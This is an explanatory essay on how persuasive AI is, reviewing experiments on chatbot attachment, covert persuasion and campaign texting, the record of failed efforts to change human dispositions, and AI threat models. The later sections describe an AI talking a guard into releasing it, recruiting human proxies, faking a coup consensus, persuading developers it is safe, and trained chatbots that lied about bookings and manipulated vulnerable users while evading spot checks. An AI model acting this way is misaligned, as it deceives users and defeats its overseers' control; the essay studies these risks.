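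The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already had. Many signatures therefore probably came from people who agreed with the cause and only needed to be asked. An AI might draw more people to a demonstration by finding sympathisers than by converting opponents.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford studied attachment. Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others British politics.

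The team made five versions of the chatbot from the language model Llama 3.1 by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with seeking relationships in the model's internal activity. The warmer versions joked, confided in people and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the colder ones were formal and more like tools.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. They also felt less understood as the weeks went on, whichever version they had.

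But people became sadder about the conversations ending. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week with all versions, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. It was also about 6 points higher with the warm versions. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, because the warmest one put some people off.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The chatbot's warmth doesn't fully explain this, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

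Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. This figure isn't the share of people the chatbots made dependent, because it includes people who used the cold versions, and sorting people by whether two ratings went up or down will put some in every category by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who used a warm version to discuss personal matters instead of a cold one to discuss politics.

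### A new disposition or an old need

People often turn to AI companions because they are lonely, isolated or dissatisfied with their human relationships, according to earlier research that *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) summarises. For these people, an attachment to a chatbot may just be a new outlet for a need they already had.

People in the AISI trial were randomly assigned to versions of the AI, so loneliness can't explain the differences between versions. The warm versions raised people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points compared with the cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

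The chatbots also don't seem to have satisfied the need, since the warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbots engaged people's existing capacity for attachment without giving them much of what they usually get from friends. A woman who grows fond of a new colleague forms an attachment without acquiring a new disposition. A lasting change in how much company she wants, or in whether she prefers machines to people, would be a change in disposition. The trial can't show whether that happened, because it measured the desire for future companionship only at the start and end of the month.

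The warm versions also led people to see the chatbot as more of a friend, by 14 points, and made them slightly more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious.

### Delusions and dependence

Some people have developed delusions during weeks of long conversations with chatbots. In a typical account, a user comes to believe they have made a great discovery, or that the chatbot is a conscious being with a special message for them. A chatbot that agrees too readily can reinforce the belief each time the user brings it up. These accounts can't show how common this is, or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

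In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*. That would be 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that about 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of emotional dependence. OpenAI described the figures as rough and said that the categories overlap.

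These figures estimate how many users show signs of illness, not how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, more than four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, and many people with the illness would use ChatGPT even if it did them no harm. The estimates can also miss users who are deluded but type nothing that reveals it. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow people from before their symptoms began and compare heavy users with similar people who used chatbots less.

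Experts cited by The Decoder think the danger is greatest for people with a history of mental health problems. The chatbot can still be a cause of the harm, because someone prone to psychosis might have stayed well without it. Experiments that exclude vulnerable people may miss the worst effects. Sabour and colleagues, for example, rightly excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress.

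OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. This measures what the chatbot writes, so we can't tell from it how many users fared better.

These cases are evidence that a person's beliefs can change drastically during conversations with an AI. But nobody chose the delusions beforehand, so the cases don't show that an AI could give a particular person a particular belief.

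### Fraud

Fraudsters want their victims to take a specific action. In romance fraud, a criminal courts someone online and then asks for money. In investment fraud, the criminal shows the victim invented profits to get them to pay in more. Language models can write convincing messages in many languages and keep up conversations with many victims at once.

It is hard to tell how much AI adds to either kind of fraud, because both were common before chatbots and victims seldom know whether a person or a language model wrote the messages. Researchers therefore can't infer AI's contribution from total losses or its success rate from individual cases.

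Other deceptions have clearer links to AI. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. AI agents have also deceived real people without authorisation during tests.

A fraudster can ignore thousands of unanswered messages if one victim sends their savings. An election campaign needs to persuade far more people.

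### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without telling them. They recruited American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

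One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of voters. The hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

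One reason was that the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the persuasion group, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Four in ten people in that group never saw a mention. But rarity wasn't the only reason, since the estimated effect on people who received a persuasive message was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

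The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject to come up within a day of the final survey, the effect of hidden persuasion was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. These people may also have differed from the others in other ways.

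Even though this effort was restrained, people in the persuasion group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. It could also train a model specifically to persuade, which the experiment didn't test.

### Campaign texts and influence operations

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of voters responded, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

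At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if the AI won over one in five people in the long conversations, roughly the rate in the open conversation about basic income, it would gain 34 to 68 votes. The response rate was lower still in a Wisconsin court election, where a group texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio.

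AI could still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it would hardly give the campaign a new kind of power.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons, Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections the way a chatbot can.

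Foreign influence operations have often failed to find an audience. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But in October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation whose claims had spread far enough to draw official denials. That operation also relied on human staff and traditional tactics, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

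### People do not have to listen

Tadepalli argues that the gap exists because people in experiments have already agreed to listen. They give the AI their attention, read long messages and tend to treat it as a trustworthy source. A canvasser in real life first has to keep people from closing the door. Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

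This explains the unanswered campaign texts well, but it applies less to a chatbot that someone already talks to every day. The experiment with hidden persuasion suggests a different obstacle there, since people become suspicious when an AI with a secret purpose stays on the subject for long. An AI companion might face neither problem if its user wanted to talk about the subject anyway.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI falls between the median person and the median professional in a range of skills that includes building relationships, deceiving people and influencing crowds as well as debating. Linch gives more weight to the limited impact of AI persuasion in the world than to the experiments, which are mostly short conversations in artificial settings.

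Linch also argues that experiments may understate what AI can do. In the covert experiment on Reddit, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Researchers who follow the usual ethical rules can't test lies like these on people who haven't consented, but a real manipulator wouldn't follow those rules.

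## What the cases have in common and whether they limit an AI

People have tried for years to change some things about themselves or others without success, while other things change in 15 minutes. The table compares the main cases, but only roughly, because the sizes are in the units that the researchers used.

| What someone tried to change | Method | Effort | Did the person want it? | Size of change | How long it lasted |
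|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to one's own sex | Prayer, counselling, psychotherapy, aversion therapy | Often years | Yes, often desperately | None that researchers could detect | – |
| Which sex a boy would grow up to find attractive | Surgery and upbringing as a girl | All of childhood | Too young to say | None in seven cases | – |
| Preferred hand | School drill and punishment | Years | Usually not | Many wrote with the right hand but still threw with the left | Decades, for writing |
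| Personality of therapy patients | Mostly psychotherapy | 24 weeks on average | They wanted to feel better | 0.37 standard deviations | Over a year |
| A personality trait the person had picked | Apps, coaching, exercises | Weeks or months | Yes | 0.22 standard deviations | At least three months in the largest trial |
| How much students value kindness | Reading and writing exercise | 30 minutes | Nobody asked them | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.43 after four weeks |
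| Loyalty of American prisoners in Korea | Lectures, isolation, rewards, threats | Up to three years | No | 21 of about 4,400 refused to go home | At least 15 of the 21 later went back |
| Willingness to join the Unification Church | Workshop | Two days | Curious enough to attend | 10% joined for over a week | 4% were members two years later |
| Warmth towards transgender people | Talk with a canvasser | 10 minutes | Nobody asked them | 10 points out of 100 | At least three months |
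| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Talk with an AI | 8 minutes | No | A fall of about 20% | At least two months |
| View of a policy | Talk with an AI | 14 minutes | No | 13.9 points out of 100 | A seventh was left after ten months |

The amount of change depended largely on what people were trying to change, and it did not increase with effort. Beliefs and attitudes changed within minutes, personality changed modestly over months, and the direction of attraction did not detectably change. Wanting to change did not guarantee it, since the clients of conversion therapy, who wanted it most, changed least.

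Slower changes lasted longer than fast ones. AI had a large effect on policy views, but most of it was gone ten months later, while the smaller changes in therapy patients' personalities were still there after a year. The changes in conspiracy beliefs and in warmth towards transgender people may be exceptions, but researchers did not track them for as long.

The exercise on kindness fits the pattern least well. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of 25 experiments, the students read that most people are more helpful than others suppose, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to convince other people that kindness matters. This half-hour exercise appears to have done more than months of therapy. But the experiment was small, and the students gave their ratings just after writing in favour of kindness.

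The cases differ in too many ways for us to isolate a cause from the table. Nobody has spent five years trying to change a voter's mind about the minimum wage, or given an AI two years to try to change whom someone finds attractive.

### Why some things resist

Arguments may fail to change attraction because it doesn't rest on reasons, but that can't explain why everything else failed too. An AI can answer the reasons a man gives for believing that the moon landings were faked, whereas a man's attraction to men involves no premise that anyone could refute. This accounts well for the difference between the top and bottom of the table. But emotional stability doesn't rest on reasons either, and therapists increase it by having people practise. Conversion therapists also used practice, along with electric shocks and prayer, without changing whom people were attracted to.

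Research on values complicates the idea further. Most people have never had to defend the view that equality is good, because hardly anyone they meet denies it. Some psychologists think this makes such values easier to change, and the review describes experiments that support this view. People changed their ratings of how important values such as helpfulness were after merely listing reasons for and against them. In another experiment, people read an attack on equality, and those who had practised arguing about it beforehand then rated it 0.57 standard deviations higher than those who had not. So a value that someone holds without reasons can be easy to change if reasons could bear on it, but it is hard to see how any could bear on attraction.

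Early development is a better explanation for attraction, and it also fits the reassigned boys and the left-handed pupils. But an early start doesn't make a trait permanent, since temperament also appears early and changes with treatment. Age didn't seem to hold back the people over 50 whom Küchler and colleagues trained either, although they did more of the weekly exercises than younger adults, which may have hidden a difference. Something more specific must be true of attraction, but nobody knows what it is.

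Another possibility is that people's everyday surroundings reverse the change. Released prisoners went back to their old friends, and someone an AI has persuaded to support a policy goes back to the same newspaper and colleagues. In an extreme case from the review of values, four people lived for 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. Their ratings of benevolence, which is concern for the people close to them, rose by about two standard deviations, and their ratings of universalism, which is concern for everyone, fell by nearly as much. This suggests that surroundings can matter a great deal, but the evidence is weak because the study had only four people and no comparison group.

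Surroundings help explain why some changes fade, but they can't explain why sexual attraction resists change in the first place. Many clients of conversion therapy belonged to churches that condemned homosexuality, and some had married someone of the other sex. Their daily lives pushed them for years towards the change they wanted, but it didn't happen.

The last explanation is that people defend whatever is part of their identity. The AI seems to have moved conspiracy believers less if they called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, which fits this explanation. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* also suggests that values people consider highly important may be harder to change on purpose, because they tend to be more stable. Benevolence is an exception, because it is no more stable in people who value it highly than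 in others. That may be why the exercise on kindness worked.

The evidence on attraction contradicts the idea that a disposition resists change because it is part of a person's identity. Lefevor and colleagues found that people still trying to change were much more likely than others to wish they were exclusively heterosexual. These people were hardly defending their attraction, but it stayed the same anyway. Bradshaw and Dehlin, in *survey says data analysis of sexual orientation change efforts*, also report that when Mormons described a change, it was often in their identity and not in their feelings. If identity kept attraction from changing, a change of identity should have made attraction easier to change.

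Attraction probably resists change because of how it develops, and strong convictions because people care about them. Attitudes hardly resist change, but they drift back. The failure of conversion therapy is therefore good evidence only about traits that resist change in the way attraction does, and personality and values don't seem to be among them.

### From human failure to AI failure

Suppose 300 people try a method and it works for none of them. If the method works for a share p of people, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the method works for fewer than about one person in 100. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for judging whether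 a treatment is safe, but only for groups of more than 30, and warns that "zero events" never proves an effect absent. How carefully and how long anyone looked for an effect also matters.

Small groups are much weaker evidence. For the seven reassigned boys, the full formula gives an upper limit of 35 per cent. Some of the men in Sullins's study of conversion therapy reported a shift to mainly heterosexual attraction, so the therapy has some reported successes, but a success rate can't be calculated from volunteers' memories.

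The limit applies only to the method people tried, however many of them failed. If 300 people with a fear of spiders discuss their childhoods for a year and stay afraid, we learn nothing about what would happen if a therapist brought a spider into the room. To set a limit on untried methods, we would have to count methods instead of people. The Mormon survey by Dehlin and colleagues listed nine, from prayer to family therapy. If all nine failed, up to 28 per cent of similar methods could still work by the same formula. This assumes the next method comes from the same pool as the nine, and a method that only a superhuman AI could devise would come from outside it.

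The people who made these efforts were also often unskilled. In the same survey, 77 per cent of the men who had tried to change relied on prayer, fasting and other forms of righteous living, which they kept up for 12 years on average. Only 37 per cent used psychotherapy, for an average of under five years. Much of the record therefore comes from people trying to change themselves, without a persuader. The counsellors who did take part often blamed childhood trauma or sin, and because they were wrong about the cause, they were unlikely to find a method that worked.

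This is a fair objection, but it would be stronger if more skilled persuaders had done visibly better. They do with policy views. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people moved attitudes by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by 13.9. There is no sign of a similar pattern for attraction. In Sullins's 2026 survey, men who had received therapy for their sexuality did no better than men who had received none. This evidence is thin, but if professional help is no better than no help, there is less reason to expect much from a more skilled persuader. Human results are therefore most informative about an AI where more skilled persuaders have done no better than less skilled ones.

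AI's advantage in supplying information doesn't help it here either, since many clients of conversion therapy already agreed with their counsellors.

### How much room there is above the best humans

Some sceptics doubt that AI can become much more persuasive than people. They argue that natural selection has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, because people who could win allies and partners left more children. It never did the same for mathematics, so they expect AI to overtake people there much sooner. But natural selection also improved human running, and a cyclist is still faster than a sprinter. Selection shaped people to talk to a few acquaintances at the speed of speech, and AI's lead over the debaters came largely from its speed. However, selection must also have favoured listeners who were hard to fool, and an AI has to get past those defences.

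A related argument is that persuasion has a low ceiling, like noughts and crosses, which a bright child can learn to play so well that no opponent can do better than draw. Successful politicians may owe more to timing than to talent, and successful salespeople to finding customers who already want to buy. The experiments show that the ceiling for text conversations about policy is at least four points above the best human estimate. They can't show how much higher it is, or whether persuasion in a marriage or a boardroom could improve by a similar amount.

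Results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI would gain little by combining the gifts of every great persuader and using whichever suits the listener, as believers in superhuman persuasion propose. Within each group of human persuaders, individuals differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so the best of 100 people would beat the average by less than two points. Conversations in which people relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were also no more persuasive than those built on facts.

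Those are averages over many listeners, however, and the argument is about matching the approach to the listener. Two persuaders with the same average could each be excellent with different people. The evidence on matching is still discouraging, since tailoring replies to Reddit users' profiles added only one percentage point. Some persuasion also depends on the speaker's relationship to the listener. A mother can persuade her son to visit at Christmas because she is his mother, and an AI using the same words would not persuade him.

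Being limited to text is a stronger reason for doubt. It may outweigh an AI's greater skill, just as a brilliant chess program that has lost half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player. When the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it lost its lead. Even at full speed, it may be fairly close to the limit of what people can read. Six AI messages of the average length, 294 words, take about seven minutes to read, which is half the length of a typical conversation. Going from 12 factual claims to 37 added about four points. If tripling the number again added another four, it would take some 110 claims and over 20 minutes of reading.

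That limit applies to one conversation. Someone who reads an AI's messages for an hour a day reads more than five million words in a year, and AI can also use speech, pictures and video. The AI may be limited more by what it can learn from the person. A man can give it a useful answer about why he distrusts banks, but he can't tell it what makes him attracted to men, because he doesn't know.

Detailed personal data might fill that gap. An AI with years of someone's messages could build a simulation of them, try thousands of approaches on it in private, and use only the best one. For this to work, the simulation has to predict how this particular person will react, including to things nobody has ever said to them. Choosing the best of thousands also tends to favor approaches whose effect the simulation overestimates. And the search can only succeed if an effective approach exists. A perfect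 simulation might show that no sequence of words would change whom the person is attracted to.

The simulation would need real results to learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations, although some sceptics think that nobody can measure it on the scale needed to train an AI to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let them share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Training an AI to change dispositions would be much slower, because it takes months to learn whether a personality trait has changed for good, whereas a person can rate a policy again as soon as the conversation ends.

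## Which threat models need deep change in people

An AI could do great harm through persuasion without changing anyone's dispositions. The table lists six threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI persuasion could cause harm. Only the last requires a lasting change in what people want.

| Threat model | What has to change | In how many people | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking someone into granting access | One act | One or two | Minutes |
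| Recruiting insiders or human proxies | Repeated acts, usually with some belief or attachment behind them | A handful | Weeks to years |
| Gathering support for a coup | Acts, and beliefs about what others will do | Dozens or hundreds in key posts | Hours or days to seize power, much longer to keep it |
| Swaying elections or AI policy | Votes, or attitudes to a policy | Thousands of voters or a few officials | Until the vote, or for as long as the policy needs support |
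| Convincing developers or officials that a system is safe | One belief | A few | Until they can no longer undo the decision |
| Slowly reshaping what a population wants | Dispositions | Millions | For good |

Linch's reasons for worry fall at both ends of this table. Besides an AI takeover, Linch describes two dangers that could arise without one. People might come to believe false things that leave them less able to cope with the arrival of superhuman AI, or they might settle into preferences they would not have reached by thinking more carefully. Only the second danger is about dispositions. Linch thinks many people in AI safety treat persuasion as one concern among many, whereas Linch would rank it near the top.

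### One person with the key

Suppose an AI runs on a computer with no internet connection, and a guard can connect it. The AI needs the guard to do this only once. The guard may regret it an hour later, but by then the AI could have copied itself elsewhere.

In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing the part of an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, in role-playing games that became known as the AI-box experiments. The other player was a gatekeeper who felt sure that no AI could succeed. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could reject any argument, however good, but had to keep reading and replying, and Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He then played three more games against people who had offered to bet thousands of dollars, won one, lost two and stopped. Another player,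 known as Tuxedage, lost at first but won two games in 2013.

These games are weak evidence. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or judge whether it would work on a real guard. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in AI, and letting out a man pretending to be an AI puts nobody in danger. Some may have given in so that other people would take the risk seriously. A real guard could also walk away, which the rules didn't allow. Still, a human won some of these games, so it would be rash to assume that a better persuader couldn't.

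Ordinary fraud is better evidence. In July 2020, hackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the company's IT department, and used the login details they obtained to take over famous people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The calls presumably didn't change how much the employees cared about security. The employees only had to hold a false belief about who was calling until the call ended.

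A company can make it harder for an AI to persuade its guards to release it by requiring two of them to agree. If an AI could persuade one guard in ten, and the guards decided independently, it would persuade both guards in a pair only once in a hundred attempts. But two guards' decisions aren't independent if they hear the same false story from the same AI. The threat model may also be going out of date, because companies now routinely connect AI agents to the internet for their work, so those agents don't need to persuade anyone to give them access.

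### Recruits and proxies

An AI that wants more than one favour needs people who will keep helping. Some believers in a modest version of superhuman persuasion imagine a likeable AI, not necessarily a brilliant one, that several talented people have become attached to. One of these people knows how to get round a company's security, another knows a politician, and a third can make a message spread online. The AI would bring together and encourage people who might otherwise never have met or trusted one another, and some might start helping before it asked.

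When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These protests don't show that users would commit a crime for a chatbot, since people also protest when a favourite café closes. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues measured people's attachment to a chatbot, but not what they would do for it.

The people who get attached to a chatbot may also not be the ones who could help it most. One LessWrong reader who finds the scenario plausible has the impression, from reading posts online, that people who say they love a chatbot are mostly women and mostly older than the young engineers and security experts an AI would find most useful. A chatbot with a different manner might attract different people.

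The fading of persuasion's effects gives little protection here, because the AI can talk to its recruits every day. A bigger obstacle for the AI is that any recruit might have second thoughts. Suppose each recruit has a 5 per cent chance every month of telling somebody. The chance that three recruits keep the secret for a month is then 0.95³, or 86 per cent. For ten recruits over a year, it is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but for any such figure a small, quick plot is far more likely to stay secret than a large, slow one.

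An AI could also work openly by backing ambitious politicians. It could advise a dozen of them, drop those who failed to advance and put more effort into the rest. It wouldn't need to change their desires, since they already wanted power, and they might not know what the AI wanted in return.

### Support for a coup

Most officers who go along with a coup don't need to want it. For Linch, persuasion includes changing what people think others believe or will do. Linch's example is convincing generals that all the other generals support a coup. If the generals believe this and act on it, it becomes true.

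Suppose ten generals all prefer the elected government but care more about not ending up on the losing side. Each will join a coup if he expects at least six of the others to join. If each expects the rest to stay loyal, none of them joins. If each instead receives a convincing but false message that six others have already joined, all ten join even though their preferences haven't changed, and their joining makes the message true.

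The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues that plotters rush to seize the radio station because a confident broadcast can convince the rest of the army that the outcome is already settled. An AI that could imitate voices and hold hundreds of conversations at once might convince them without the radio station.

The plan's weakness is that generals can check the messages. One of them may drive over to see a colleague, and a single exposed forgery could make everyone doubt the other messages. But the generals have to believe the lie for only a few hours, so the outcome depends on whether anyone checks in time.

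Some sceptics doubt that even a brilliant persuader could plan a seizure of power. They compare power to an efficient market, where rivals quickly notice and resist anyone who gains too much, and they attribute the success of Lenin or Napoleon largely to circumstances. Lenin did fail for years before a war gave him his chance. But an AI could also wait for a crisis and prepare in several countries at once.

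Holding on to power is harder than seizing it, because soldiers and officials have to keep obeying. A new ruler usually secures their obedience through pay, fear and surveillance, so it may no longer matter if the effect of a persuasive conversation has faded.

### Elections and laws

The fading of persuasion should protect people most in elections, though this depends heavily on timing. An AI's effect on policy views was mostly gone ten months later, but a voter only has to hold a view until she votes. A campaign that reached people in the last week would lose little to fading, though most people would still ignore its messages.

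Lasting support for a policy is different, because persuasion that fades in months would have to continue for as long as the policy did. A government that wants to keep an unpopular tax for ten years, for example, has to persuade voters again at every election, and its opponents can use AI too.

But laws can outlast the opinions that produced them. Repealing a law takes another majority, and the people who briefly supported it may not care enough to demand a repeal. Sometimes very few people make the decision. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that California's legislature had passed. At that stage, the bill's opponents needed to convince only one person, and he had to stay convinced only until he signed the veto.

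AI persuasion might also harm AI policy even if no one intends it to. If advertisers, parties and governments all get somewhat better at persuading, people may get somewhat worse at telling which problems are real. One writer described this danger before today's chatbots existed and expected the decline to be gradual. The writer gave a 5 per cent chance that it matters more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, reasoning that a society can lose its ability to prevent a takeover long before the takeover happens. Printing and radio also gave propagandists new powers, but some readers replied that both seem to have helped the truth in the long run, once more people could use them.

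### Convincing people that a system is safe

An AI trying to persuade its developers to release it, or to give it more authority, may need to change only one belief in a few people. Many of them will already lean towards agreeing, because they have spent years building the system and have money at stake, and because someone who expected AI to end in disaster would be less likely to run an AI company.

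*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have strong reasons to keep trusting a capable AI, unlike a salesman, because it will usually be right and they will do better by trusting it. The danger is that they won't notice the few occasions when it misleads them, or won't investigate if they do. In the experiments on AI persuasion, people often failed to notice when an AI misled them.

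Developers have a simple defence in principle, which is to ignore what the AI says about itself. Both a safe system and a dangerous one trying to get released would say that they are safe. If both are equally certain to say so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement is not evidence. A developer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of danger should still think so afterwards.

This defence works only if the developers have other evidence that the AI can't influence. If the AI also wrote the tests, ran them and summarised the results, the developers may be taking its word without realising it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists sabotage of code, research and decisions as three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances,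 but Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation.

Sceptics add that leaders have always had advisers with their own agendas, and cope by listening to several who disagree. They also doubt that companies would let an AI speak freely on a question as important as whether it is misaligned. That is reassuring as long as leaders can follow the arguments. If the subject becomes too complicated for them to judge between advisers, they will have to defer to one.

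How long the belief has to last depends on whether the developers can reverse the decision it leads to. A company that changes its mind a month later can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people will have copies that nobody can recall.

### Reshaping what people want

An AI might change what people want even if nobody intended it to. Many systems learn from users' reactions, measured by clicks, ratings or time spent. A system can get better reactions by giving people what they like, or by changing what they like into something easier to provide.

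Micah Carroll, an AI researcher, has worked on this problem with several colleagues since about 2021. The core of it fits in one formula. Let aₜ be what the system shows a person at step t, let θₜ be that person's preferences at that moment, and let r be how much they like it. A system that learns from reactions as they come in tries to maximise

r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + … + r(aₙ, θₙ)

What the system shows can change θ, so the system gains by pushing θ to wherever the scores are highest.

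Suppose a man rates cooking videos at 6 out of 10 and angry political videos at 4. His taste for cooking videos is stable, but each political video raises his rating of the next one by a point, up to 10. Ten cooking videos would total 60 points and ten political videos would total 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10, or 79, so a system that maximizes his total rating shows him politics. This serves him badly by his original preferences, which put the political videos at only 40 points, but very well by his final preferences, which put them at 100.

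Judging the system by a person's original preferences would remove the incentive to change them, but would also penalize a system that helped someone learn to enjoy opera. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each either left the AI with a reason to influence people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be much use.

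Later that year Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested whether language models would learn to exploit users' feedback. They trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. Some chatbots learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed. One encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users could be manipulated, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, which would make the problem hard to spot in a random check. Extra safety training and automated filtering of the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

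The experiments show that the incentive is real and that fairly small models can learn to follow it, but not that an AI can change what a person wants. The simulated users had no lasting desires that could be changed, and the chatbots mostly got better ratings by lying or by approving of what a user already felt tempted to do. A similar problem occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

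The record of failed change efforts applies most directly to this threat model. It makes it unlikely that years of friendly conversation would redirect people's sexual attraction. It is much less informative about tastes, or about how much company people want from machines, which the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial shifted slightly in a month. The fading of such effects wouldn't help much if the influence never stopped, but it would matter if people gave up the chatbot or if several AIs pulled them in different directions.

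Persuasion can also keep people from changing. A movement or government could use AI to answer its followers' doubts as they arose, so that fewer of them left. Their values would be harder to change than values are now. For anyone who fears that humanity will lock in its present mistakes, preventing change in this way is at least as worrying as using AI to give people new values. It is probably also easier, because adult values are already stable.

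### How safety rules define the danger

Google DeepMind, the European Union and OpenAI all define dangerous persuasion in terms of what people believe or do, and none of their definitions requires a change in dispositions. Linch's definition is wider and includes changing people's preferences, emotions and sense of who they are.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the rules it uses to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of those rules, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was still the newest five months later, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In that version, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular situations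 where a lot is at stake, and if the change is likely to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

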